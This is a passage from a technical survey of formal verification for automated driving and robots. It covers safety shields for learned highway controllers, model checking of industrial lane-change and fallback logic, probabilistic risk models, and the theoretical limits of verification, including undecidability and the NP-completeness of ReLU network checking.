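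| Adversarial, three lanes | none | 50 | 0.35 km |
| Adversarial, three lanes | keep right | 1 | 1.97 km |

Including the drives at two decisions per second, there were 210 crashes in 400 drives without an enforcer and one crash in 800 drives with one. This is a large effect, but 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks trained to crash. The base network crashed in 10 of its 200 drives without an enforcer, all 10 on the three-lane road.

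A car can also avoid crashes by hardly moving, and under "super safe" the base network covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. With guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 5 m/s², a top speed of 40 m/s and one second between decisions, the worst-case distance would be 245 metres. That exceeds the network's viewing range, so the enforcer would brake whenever any car was in view. Once the car ahead is out of view, the enforcer switches off and the base network slows the car to a halt.

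The one crash with an enforcer happened because the network receives data only on the four nearest cars ahead. On the three-lane road, four cars in other lanes can keep a car in the network's own lane out of the data. In this drive, the missing car entered the data only as the network's car was overtaking another vehicle, and with one decision per second the network could not respond in time. With two decisions per second, there was no crash in the original 50 drives or in 50 more. A true crash rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with 100 drives without a crash.

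The team also checked the enforcer's rules with the model checker nuXmv. The rules involve real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, and a first attempt using temporal logic did not succeed. The team then restated the properties as invariants, which nuXmv proved, including "if the gap is at most the safe distance, the next action is 'slower'". This proof shows that the program follows the rule, but not that the rule prevents collisions, because the property does not mention the car's motion. The supplied networks also use the simulator's target speeds, so "slower" lowers a target that may still be above the car's actual speed, and the car may at first speed up. This seems to have done little harm in the drives, probably because repeated "slower" commands soon bring the target below the actual speed.

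The rule for keeping right is also incomplete, because it counts a lane as free if no car would be visible ahead after the move, regardless of cars coming up from behind.

The enforcer added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per drive on average. That is about 0.03 seconds per decision, well within the half-second available at two decisions per second.

### Model checking while the car drives

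A search of every highway situation would be enormous. Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, search only the situations that can follow from the present one. At each decision their shield works as follows:

1. The network ranks its possible actions.
2. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into a model of the road.
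3. It takes the highest-ranked action and searches the model for a run, up to the next decision, that breaks the safety rule.
4. If it finds one, it moves on to the next action. Otherwise the car carries out the action.

This avoids state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states. The safety rule requires that the time to collision with any other car never fall below 2 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the other car divided by the speed at which the two cars approach each other. The threshold follows a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings, which treat 2 seconds as the boundary for emergency action.

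In tests on one-lane and three-lane roads, Tran and colleagues found that the shield effectively prevented collisions and barely reduced driving efficiency.

They argue that looking ahead to the next decision is enough. This is true only if every state the shield permits still has a safe action available at the next decision. An invariant guarantees this, but a limit on time to collision does not. Two cars travelling nose to tail at the same speed are not approaching each other, so their time to collision is infinite, but the car behind cannot stop in time if the one in front brakes hard.

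### ProB, Stark and a shield computed in advance

The case study's authors belong to the HHU STUPS Group, which had already modelled the same simulator in the language B. The group's *Highway Environment B Model* includes scenarios with and without a shield, among them a collision during a change to the left lane. ProB, a tool that executes and checks B models, computes which actions the model allows, and the network chooses among them. Bombarda and colleagues point out that the network must therefore be able to accept a list of allowed actions, whereas their own enforcer works with any network because it only replaces the output. Prebet and colleagues note that the B model does not describe continuous motion explicitly.

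*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) models both the highway and the driving program in Stark, a tool for systems that operate under uncertainty. It examines whether the car stays safe when something disturbs it, using statistical model checking, which runs a model many times at random and estimates how likely a property is to hold. The braking proof does not address this question because it assumes exact positions and speeds. But random runs can miss rare cases, just as test drives can. The paper also discusses how to apply Stark to trained networks.

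*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the whole shield for highway-env before the car drives. The shield keeps a distance of 20 metres and looks ahead without a time limit. Computing it took 0.1 seconds for two lanes at a fixed speed and 50 seconds for three lanes at varying speeds. The unlimited look-ahead removes the weakness of checking only as far as the next decision, but the guarantee still depends on how hard the other cars can brake in the model.

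### How much road each rule requires

The rules can be compared on one example. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind another at 25 and wants to hold its speed for one more second. As before, it can brake at 5 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The clear road it needs is:

| Rule | Clear road needed |
|---|---|
| Proved condition (Prebet and colleagues) | 80.9 m |
| "Safe" enforcer (Bombarda and colleagues) | 115.9 m |
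| 2 seconds to collision, if the front car holds its speed | 15 m |
| 2 seconds to collision, if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² | 35 m |

The "safe" enforcer always accounts for the possibility of full acceleration, as the 2011 highway proof did, so between 80.9 and 115.9 metres it brakes even though the car could safely coast.

The 2-second rule allows situations in which a collision can no longer be avoided. Suppose there are 35 metres of clear road between the cars when the front car starts to brake as hard as it can. A second later the front car is 26 metres ahead and travelling at 17 metres per second, so the time to collision is exactly 2 seconds and the rule is satisfied. The front car will stop after another 18 metres, so the car behind has 44 metres in which to stop but needs 90.

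All these rules nevertheless had similar results in the simulated drives, with few or no crashes, probably because ordinary traffic in highway-env seldom creates situations where their differences matter. The first network went from no crashes to 996 when the car in front made emergency stops, and the same test would probably reveal differences between the shields. The teams agree that a simple check on each action makes a learned driver much safer in this simulator. Only the exhaustive check of the networks showed that a driver with no crashes in simulation was still unsafe, and that check covered a single lane. The evidence for these shields on roads with several lanes, where the one crash under an enforcer occurred, comes mainly from test drives.

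## Reports from industrial software and physical robots

The highway teams could choose their simulator settings and retrain their networks, but a company that develops automated cars already has decision software, which its engineers wrote in ordinary programming languages and change often. Two reports describe attempts to check such software or designs.

### A car that signals right and moves left

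Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a module from Zenuity, a developer of driving software. The module, the Lateral State Manager, keeps track of lane changes. A planner sends it a request to change left, change right or do neither. The manager then works through the stages of the manoeuvre and sends commands to a second planner, which calculates the path.

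An earlier study had found a serious fault in this module. In some circumstances the car could indicate right and check the right-hand lane for traffic, then move left once the right-hand lane was clear. Selvaraj and colleagues turned this into one requirement, that the car always moves to the side it has indicated, and tried three methods on it:

| Method and tool | How the team expressed the requirement | Result |
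|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control theory, with Supremica | a lane change to the wrong side leads to a dead end | violated; counterexample of 43 events |
| Model checking, with TLA+ | an invariant: no finished lane change has different indicated and actual sides | violated; counterexample of 5 steps |
| Contract-based proof, with SPARK | a condition that must be true when one procedure ends | inconclusive |

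Engineers normally use supervisory control theory to build a supervisor, a program that blocks events that would lead a machine into an unwanted state, but the team used only the theory's checking methods. Supremica checks whether a machine can always still reach an acceptable end state, which the usual temporal logic cannot express directly. The team added a small component that compares the two sides when a lane change finishes and enters a dead end if they differ. The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states, and Supremica found a route to the dead end in less than a second.

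The TLA+ language describes a system by its starting states and permitted steps. The module's TLA+ translation took 250 lines. Its counterexample was shorter than the Supremica model's, partly because one TLA+ step covers a whole function, which the Supremica model splits into several events.

SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada, works on one procedure at a time. Each procedure has a contract stating what must be true when it starts and what will then be true when it ends, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets the contract. SPARK proved most of the contracts automatically but reported that a few might fail, including the one for the lane-change requirement. Such a warning can mean that the code is wrong or that the prover needs more intermediate facts, and the team could not tell which without further manual work. SPARK is better suited to finding faults such as a division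 by zero that crashes the program. Including these faults would have made the other two models much more complicated.

The original module was in MATLAB, so Selvaraj and colleagues translated it by hand three times. SPARK's usual advantage is that it checks the source code itself, but here it checked a rewritten copy. Engineers would also have to repeat every later change to the MATLAB code in each model. The team found the tools easy enough to learn, but had difficulty deciding how much detail to include and stating the requirement precisely. They considered the counterexamples by far the most valuable result of this work.

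The study shows that two of the methods can detect a dangerous fault in real software. But the team already knew about the fault and checked only one requirement of one module, so the result does not indicate how many unknown faults the methods would find.

To avoid the manual translation, Selvaraj later tried learning a model of the same module automatically. A learning algorithm such as L\*, one of the two that Selvaraj used, runs the program on many input sequences. It groups the sequences after which the program appears to behave identically, and each group becomes a state of the model. Selvaraj presents the work as a proof of concept. Its basic limitation is that the model comes from a finite number of runs. If two situations differ only after a long sequence that the algorithm never tried, the algorithm merges them into one state, and even an exhaustive search of the model will miss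 the difference.

### 1,806 combinations of failures

A car that lets its driver look away from the road cannot simply shut down its automation when a part fails, because the driver needs time to take over. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020), by researchers at the University of Stuttgart and BMW, examines a design with a primary control system and a backup. Its arbitration logic selects normal operation or one of three fallback modes, depending on the state of the control units, data links and power supplies. The team wanted to prove that the logic selects the right mode in time after any one or two failures.

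The team's model, written for the model checker NuSMV, had about 1,500 lines, 69 state variables and 38 properties in temporal logic. Each step of the model represents 10 milliseconds. There are 42 failure states, and the correct fallback can depend on which failure comes first, so the team checked 42 single failures and 42 × 42 ordered pairs, 1,806 cases in total. The written specification did not fully explain how to treat the timing of two failures, so the team had to agree on their own assumptions, including that each failure occurs only once in a run.

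NuSMV's ordinary search covers runs of any length, but it ran out of memory on some combinations, and the team stopped it on others after several hours. One cause was that properties about whether an event had ever happened were very slow to check, so the team replaced each with a flag that turns on when the event happens and stays on. This was not enough, so they switched to bounded model checking, which copies the model's variables for every step up to a fixed limit. A solver then looks for values that link the copies into a run that breaks the property. With a limit of 70 steps, each property took less than 15 minutes, and all 1,806 cases took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

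Seventy steps cover only 0.7 seconds, and the system spends the first 15 steps starting up. The team assumed that failures occur soon after startup and that the system is stable again once it has switched modes, so checking longer runs should reveal no new failures. This is plausible for logic that reacts within a few steps, but the team did not prove it. A fallback mode that switched itself off after one second would pass the check, although the car may need that mode until the driver takes over or the car stops.

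In the model, all control units also run at the same time, while in the car they run in varying orders. The team tried to model these orders with an outdated NuSMV feature, but it let a unit pause for any length of time, which produced many false counterexamples. They left the varying orders out and warn that the check could miss faults that depend on them.

Fritzsch and colleagues do not mention any faults that the search found in the design. Their report is good evidence that a model of this size can be checked when the length of its runs is limited, but it does not show that model checking catches errors that testing would miss.

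### A small robot that searches for its next moves

A robot can search a much smaller model if it rebuilds the model whenever it meets an obstacle. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) built a model checker into the code of a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. The robot uses model checking to produce its plan, whereas the highway shield of Tran and colleagues used it to reject a network's unsafe actions.

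When the laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the program updates a model of 15 states with the free distances in each direction. The model includes only straight driving and 90-degree turns. The program then checks the statement "no safe path leads to open space". If the statement is false, the counterexample is a safe path, and the robot follows it. There are three kinds of plan:

- two steps: turn left or right and drive on;
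- three steps, for a robot with too little room on either side: turn twice the same way and drive back;
- four steps: turn, drive to the next obstacle, turn again and drive on.

An earlier system based on Spin took about three seconds per plan, although the search itself took only about 20 milliseconds. Most of the rest went to compiling the model and exchanging messages with a simulator, and the built-in checker does neither. Its slowest plan took 21.62 milliseconds, well within the team's 100-millisecond deadline, and the search used at most 372 bytes of memory. The scanner delivers a new scan only about every 200 milliseconds, so the sensor limits how quickly the robot can react more than the planning does.

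The team compared this robot with one that reacts to a single obstacle at a time. Each robot made 45 runs starting inside a cul-de-sac. The planning robot took shorter routes and never collided, while the reactive robot collided three times. If both methods were equally risky, all three collisions would still fall to the reactive robot about 12% of the time, so the collision counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. In two five-minute runs each in a larger enclosure, the reactive robot collided six times and the planning robot never did. The reactive robot also went back into a cul-de-sac in both runs and spent 89 and 79 seconds there.

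The planning robot once had to turn around three times in a row to get out of the cul-de-sac, and the team accept that it might get trapped elsewhere. Nothing around the robot moved during the trials. The plans are safe only if the robot turns accurately enough and the scanner's errors stay within limits, but this robot tended to veer right when it was meant to drive straight.

In *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, Chandler (2025) extended the method so that the robot could drive to a goal one metre away, beyond an obstacle. It reached the goal in all 30 runs without a collision. A simpler planner reached it in 13 of 30 runs, with 14 collisions. But the program had to repeat its short search until the plan reached the goal, and the slowest plan took 120.3 milliseconds, which missed the deadline. Planning for a more distant goal would take even longer. When Chandler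 capped planning depth at five, the slowest plan took 83.7 milliseconds, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 runs. Chandler did not test the robot in clutter or narrow passages. Chandler and colleagues describe their goal-directed extension as brittle and recommend starting afresh.

### Collision probabilities in a car park and a warehouse

A team at the University of Sheffield had already combined checks before and during a drive. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) equipped a Tata Ace, a small electric goods vehicle, to look for a space in a car park at 5 miles per hour. Its decision program slows the vehicle to 2 miles per hour when a moving object ahead comes within 6 metres, and stops it when the object comes within 3 metres.

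Before the drive, the team used MCMAS, the model checker from the Autosub6000 study, to check that the program's rules never make the same fact both true and false and that its reasoning always reaches a stable state. The search covered 1,052,670 states in 0.038 seconds. Both properties concern the program's logic, not collisions.

During the drive, the program builds small probabilistic models of nearby people and cars every 100 milliseconds, and the model checker PRISM calculates the risk of the planned path. In a simulated example, the highest probability of coming within about a metre was 0.252 for a pedestrian and 0.003 for an oncoming car. Both calculations together took 0.055 seconds. The pedestrian figure depends on assumptions, such as a 0.6 probability that the pedestrian keeps to the same path and a 0.1 probability of stopping. The team drew on recordings of real behaviour, but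 they warn that the values may not match how the particular people near the car act.

Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, instead derive the probabilities from tests of the vehicle. Their example is a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. They describe its situation by four yes-or-no facts: whether it is passing through a door, and whether there is an obstacle, a person or another robot nearby. That gives 16 situations. Engineers record how often one situation changes into another or ends in a failure such as a collision, and use these frequencies to build a Markov chain. Two of the situations have these probabilities of failure and change per step:

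| What happens next | Nothing nearby | Person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Situation stays the same | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Failure | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Change to another situation | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A model checker can then calculate the risk over a whole patrol. Even if nothing came near the vehicle, a risk of 0.01 per step would give about a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and failure would be certain given unlimited time. A useful safety requirement therefore needs a time limit as well as a maximum probability.

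The calculation covers every path through the chain, but the chain contains only situations that arose in the tests. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that it may omit rare but dangerous ones. The estimates for the situations it includes are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of tests.

### Sampling runs of robot software

The software of a whole robot may have too many states to search completely, unlike a chain of 16 situations. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Bosch and the French research organisation CEA for software built with ROS 2, a widely used framework that connects a robot's programs. The tool translates a description of the software and its surroundings into a probabilistic model. A second program then applies statistical model checking, which samples runs at random, as the Stark tool did for the highway problem.

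The submarine looking for a pipeline illustrates the difference from an exhaustive calculation. Solving an equation that covered all the possible runs gave a probability of success of 0.983. A sampler would simulate perhaps 1,000 searches, count the successes and usually get a result between 0.975 and 0.991. To get within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being further away, a standard formula says that it is enough to sample

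N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, N is about 18,445. The number of states does not appear in the formula. A model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with ten, although each run may take longer. Henkel and colleagues report that their checking time grew in proportion to the size of the model, while that of an existing method grew exponentially.

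The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in one run in a million, a sample of 18,445 runs has about a 2% chance of including it. An exhaustive search that finishes will find the failure however rare it is. A sampler also needs a rule for each choice the model leaves open. If two messages could arrive in either order, an exhaustive search can cover both orders, but a sampler has to pick one in each run. It may therefore miss a fault that depends on a particular series of such choices.

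In their case study, Henkel and colleagues found problems in the software of a robot that handles objects, with a check that took less than a second on consumer hardware. The robot was not a vehicle, but it uses ROS 2, as does some vehicle software, including Autoware. The tool reads the robot's behaviour tree directly, which reduces manual work, but engineers still have to model the tree's individual actions, the other programs and the surroundings.

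### The labour of models and proofs

Neither industrial report gives the number of hours worked. Fritzsch and colleagues call the effort of modelling a complex system immense. They also cite an account of six case studies over eight years at the truck maker Scania, where the engineering documents were too ambiguous to verify the software against. Proofs about complete programs have taken even more effort. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

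Language models could reduce this effort, because they can write both programs and proofs. A proof checker can test every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

This approach should suit much of a vehicle's lower-level software. Code that unpacks sensor messages or runs a safety monitor can crash on unexpected input, and the requirement that it never crash with a memory error is the same in a car as in any other program. Language models could probably also suggest the intermediate facts that provers such as SPARK need, since the prover would reject any suggestion it could not prove.

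Writing the lane-change requirement is harder to automate. Someone had to decide that the indicated side must match the actual side, and work out which variables in the code represent them. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A proof about one program running alone would also miss some faults that depend on the order in which the vehicle's many concurrent programs run. Nor can a proof about the code establish how well the brakes work on a wet road. Even if proofs became easier to produce, engineers would therefore still have most of the work of writing requirements and measuring the vehicle's surroundings.

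### Missing evidence from the road

None of these studies compares the accident rates of similar vehicles with and without formal verification. Comparing fatal accidents would require a very large amount of driving. Selvaraj gives the death rate on US roads as 1.34 per 100 million miles. If one fleet had this rate and verification halved it in another, each fleet would have to drive about 3.5 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Minor collisions and emergency stops are more frequent, so comparing them would require less driving, but they measure safety less directly.

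Smaller comparisons would be more practical. Two teams could examine the same version of a program, one by testing and the other by model checking, and record the faults they find and the hours they spend. The Zenuity study was similar, but it compared three formal methods on a known fault and did not include ordinary testing. A manufacturer could also count the faults that appear after release in verified and unverified modules. It would have to account for how engineers chose which modules to verify, since they may have picked the simplest or the most dangerous ones.

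## What theory says cannot be searched or calculated

A check of a vehicle's software can fail to finish for three reasons. The model may have more states than a computer can visit, as when NuSMV ran out of memory on the BMW design. The algorithm may always reach an answer eventually but take far too long on some problems. Or there may be a proof that no algorithm can answer every question of that kind. More memory and better tools help when there are too many states. When no general algorithm exists, engineers have to ask a narrower question or find a proof for their particular vehicle.

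### How quickly the states multiply

Take a car on a stretch of road that the model divides into 10 positions, with 5 possible speeds and 3 lanes. The car has 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 states, and each further car multiplies the total by 150:

| Cars | States | Time to visit them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | less than a microsecond |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | about 3 hours |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10²¹ | about 180,000 years |

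A model that gives each of ten cars only 10 possible positions is crude, but allowing 100 positions per car would multiply the number of states by ten billion. This rapid growth is called state explosion.

If all six cars follow the same rules and the property being checked treats them alike, swapping two cars gives an equivalent state, and a search needs to visit only one state from each group of equivalent states. That leaves about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ states for six cars and 2.1 × 10¹⁵ for ten. But Donaldson (2026) points out that the saving is smaller when a system has less symmetry. For components arranged in a ring, it grows only linearly with the number of components, and without symmetry there is no saving.

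### Symbolic search, abstraction and bounded search

Symbolic search handles whole sets of states at once by describing each set with a condition. For example, "car 1 is in the left lane" describes 3.8 trillion states of the six-car model. The tool starts with a condition for the starting states, works out a condition for the states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear. The Autosub6000 search covered its 47 billion reachable states this way.

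The drawback is that nobody can easily predict how much memory the search will need. Suppose a binary decision diagram has to test whether two cars are at the same position, and each position is a 20-bit number. If the diagram compares the numbers bit by bit, it needs 60 nodes, each testing one bit. If it tests all the bits of one number first, it needs a separate branch for each of about a million possible values. Solvers can be just as sensitive to how a problem is written. Donaldson reports that renaming parts of a program can make a previously successful proof run out of time, and that such problems delayed the release of verified software at Amazon Web Services.

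Abstraction merges states by discarding detail. If the model replaces the 10 positions with "near" and "far", each car has 30 states and six cars together have 729 million, which can be searched in less than a second at the speed in the table. A safety property that holds in the merged model also holds in the original, as long as the merged model allows every step the original allows.

The merged model usually also allows steps that the real system cannot take, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a car starts at position 10, moves at most one position per step, and is "near" from position 5 downwards. It needs five steps to become near. In the merged model, a "far" car might be at position 6, so it can become near in one step. If the controller needs three steps to react, the search will report a collision that cannot happen. The tool can use this false counterexample to split "far" into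 smaller zones and try again, but Donaldson notes that this refinement sometimes continues forever without reaching a proof.

Bounded search covers only runs up to a fixed length, such as the BMW team's 70 steps. Eight bits can record the state of one car, so 70 steps of the six-car model give a solver about 3,400 true-or-false unknowns, which is manageable. A long enough bound would cover every reachable state of a finite model, but in the worst case that bound would be almost as large as the number of states.

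*On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching* (2016) studies another way to bound the search, which limits how often a processor switches between threads but leaves each thread a lot of freedom between switches. Sampling also avoids the state explosion, but it can miss rare faults.

### Why no program can check every controller

A question is decidable if some program gives the correct answer for every input in finite time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable. Suppose a program H could always solve it. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

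This carries over to vehicles by a reduction, a way of turning one problem into another:

1. Take any program P.
2. Write a controller that keeps a car parked and runs one step of P every second.
3. If P stops, the controller drives the car into a wall.

In theory, a controller could run any program P and crash the car only if P stops. The car is then safe exactly when P never stops, so a checker that gave the right answer for every controller would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A search will eventually find the crash if P stops, but if P runs forever, the search may never be able to rule a crash out.

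The argument requires unlimited memory, but two counters are enough if the program can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. A delivery robot has the two counters if it counts its deliveries and its failed attempts with no upper limit on either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a neural network only four units wide can also carry out any computation if each output becomes the next input.

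Every real computer has limited memory, so a search of its states must end, which makes the problem decidable in principle. But a single megabyte of memory has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ possible contents, a number with about 2.5 million digits, far too many to search exhaustively.

### Clocks, stopwatches and ordinary driving

In a hybrid system, one real number can serve as unlimited memory. Timed automata, the models that UPPAAL checks, avoid this because their clocks all run at the same speed and can only restart from a fixed value. A tool can therefore sort the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many groups.

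Unlike a clock, a stopwatch can pause. A model needs one to record, for example, the total time a driver has looked away from the road. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1995) that adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton makes it undecidable whether the system can reach a given state.

Such proofs store a counter as a length of time. The number n might be stored as 1/2ⁿ seconds, so 3 becomes ⅛ of a second. Subtracting 1 then means doubling the time, which a stopwatch can do by running for two separate stretches of ⅛ of a second. To add 1, the model picks a shorter time and checks that doubling it gives the old one. With two such counters, the model can run any program, so verifying such models in general would require solving the halting problem.

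Similar results apply to simple models of driving. In a rectangular hybrid automaton, each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits, such as a position that advances at 25 to 30 metres per second. Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis* that no algorithm can verify safety properties for every such automaton, again by reduction from two-counter machines. The problem becomes decidable if every quantity resets whenever the limits on its rate change. Ordinary driving breaks this condition, because a car's position does not reset when the car slows from 30 metres per second to 10.

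No physical stopwatch can distinguish 1/2⁶⁰ of a second from 1/2⁶¹, so no vehicle could carry out these computations. But the models contain exact numbers, and the tools have to work on the models. Designers of automatic tools therefore restrict the kinds of motion that a model may contain. These restrictions are probably part of why Roohi and colleagues, who list six separate obstacles, could not express their highway problems in any of nine tools.

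### An unlimited number of vehicles

Whether fleets of identical robots are safe at every size is undecidable in general. A fleet of five or six has a finite number of states and can be checked, but checking both does not show that a fleet of seven is safe.

This is because a line of n cars can run a program P for as long as P needs no more than n symbols of memory. Each car stores one symbol and exchanges messages with its neighbours. If the cars are set up so that one crashes when P stops, fleets of every size are safe exactly when P never stops.

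This construction depends on each car being able to identify its neighbours. Esparza, in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, surveys systems in which arbitrarily many components run the same finite program and have no identities. An algorithm can often decide whether any component in such a system reaches an unsafe state, but the computation required varies greatly with how the components communicate.

### A proof for arbitrarily many aircraft

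Undecidability means that no single program can settle every case, but it does not prevent anyone from settling a particular one. For example, the halting problem is undecidable, yet a program consisting only of "add 1, and repeat for ever" clearly never stops.

*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) is a much more useful case. It proves that a set of collision-avoidance rules keeps any number of aircraft at least a distance p apart, for any length of time. The problem combines continuous motion with an unlimited number of vehicles, each of which makes verification undecidable in general.

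Each aircraft moves in a two-dimensional plane at a constant speed v and can turn at up to Ω radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of v/Ω. At 100 metres per second and 0.05 radians per second (about 3 degrees), the radius is 2 kilometres. The rules place a disc of twice that radius, here 4 kilometres, around each aircraft. In free flight the disc moves with the aircraft. If two discs come within a distance p of each other, their aircraft begin to circle and the discs stay where they are. An aircraft may stop circling only when it is back at the centre of its disc.

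The proof uses three invariants:

- in free flight, the aircraft is at the centre of its disc;
- any two discs are at least p apart;
- the centre of the tightest circle that the aircraft could now fly, on its chosen side, is no more than one turning radius from the centre of the disc.

The last condition guarantees that the circle fits inside the disc. Every aircraft can stay in its own disc, and the discs are at least p apart, so the aircraft are also at least p apart. With p = 1 kilometre, the centres of two discs in the example are at least 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 kilometres apart.

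The number of aircraft makes no difference because each condition concerns one aircraft or one pair. If a third aircraft approaches two that are already circling, it has to stop its own disc a kilometre short of theirs, and the other two don't have to react. The team also proved a version with discs of half the radius, placed to one side of the aircraft, so the centres in the example can come within 5 kilometres of each other. An aircraft may switch its disc to the other side if there is room, but two aircraft may not switch at the same time.

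The team guided the prover KeYmaeraD with scripts of 330 and 309 lines. The theorem's model assumes that the discs stop moving the moment they are p apart, which leaves no time to react. If two aircraft in the example approached head-on and each took 2 seconds to begin circling, the gap between their discs would shrink from 1,000 metres to 600. The model also leaves out altitude, wind and sensor error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that aircraft reach their destinations, because aircraft that circle forever satisfy it.

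### Arithmetic with and without the sine function

The proofs about cars and aircraft end in formulas about real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide any such formula that contains only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and "for all" or "there exists". His method removes the quantified variables one at a time.

Suppose a car is closing on a stationary obstacle at speed c, at a distance g, and brakes at rate a. It avoids the obstacle if

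for all t ≥ 0: g − ct + at²/2 > 0

For positive braking a and speed c, removing the time t leaves c² < 2ag, where g is the distance available for stopping. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs more than 400/10 = 40 metres. Because the inequality doesn't contain t, a monitor can check it with a couple of multiplications.

Tarski's theorem guarantees that an answer can be computed, but not that it can be computed quickly. In the worst case, the length of the formula that remains grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For three variables that is 256, for five about 4 billion, and for seven about 3 × 10³⁸. Most formulas from vehicles are far from the worst case, but each additional car or unknown delay adds variables. This is why the ACAS X researchers had to derive their quick formulas by hand.

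Turning also makes verification harder. A vehicle that turns at a constant rate follows a circle, and the usual formula for its position after t seconds contains sines and cosines. No algorithm can decide the truth of every formula that may use the sine of any real number. The sine of x is 0 exactly when x is a whole multiple of π, so such formulas can define the whole numbers. They can therefore express the statement that an equation has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. This argument requires an unlimited range of angles, so it does not apply if a manoeuvre is limited to less than one full turn, although that limit alone does not supply an algorithm.

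The aircraft proof avoids sines altogether. It stores the direction of flight as two numbers, d₁ and d₂, and describes a left turn by how they change:

d₁′ = −ωd₂ and d₂′ = ωd₁

where ω is the turning rate. The position changes at the rates vd₁ and vd₂. For a circle of radius r, the centre is at (x₁ − rd₂, x₂ + rd₁), and it moves at the rates

(v − rω)d₁ and (v − rω)d₂

Since r = v/ω, both are zero. The centre stays still, so the aircraft remains on the same circle for ever. The proof uses only multiplication and does not require calculating where the aircraft is on the circle.

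### Checking a ReLU network is NP-complete

An algorithm exists for verifying a ReLU network, because one could try every combination of active and inactive units, but it may take too long. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which every problem in NP can be reduced in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

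Deciding whether some input in a given range makes a neural network produce a dangerous output is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a list of which units are active is a suitable certificate, because a computer can solve the remaining linear conditions in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had used the dangerous input itself as the certificate, which also requires showing that the input can be written with few enough digits.

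To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, one turns a known hard problem into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction with four ReLUs per clause. The inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Three units detect the true parts of the clause, and the fourth subtracts any excess:

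| True parts of the clause | Three units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 exactly when some choice of values satisfies all of them. If an output of m/3 steered a car off the road, checking whether the car could leave the road would mean solving 3-SAT. Fractional inputs such as 0.4 do not help, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found that earlier constructions wrongly allowed fractional solutions that matched no choice of true and false, although their conclusion was right.

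*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a network has no dangerous input is co-NP-complete for several versions of the problem. A dangerous input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof of safety for every safe network.

Soltanalian showed that networks can be hard to check even when their weights are not perfectly matched. The proof adds small random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of specially constructed networks. The noise leaves the correct verdict unchanged with a probability above 99.96%. No exact verifier can therefore be fast on average for every network with such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem does not cover typical trained networks, and the best verifiers solve most of the problems in the annual competition.

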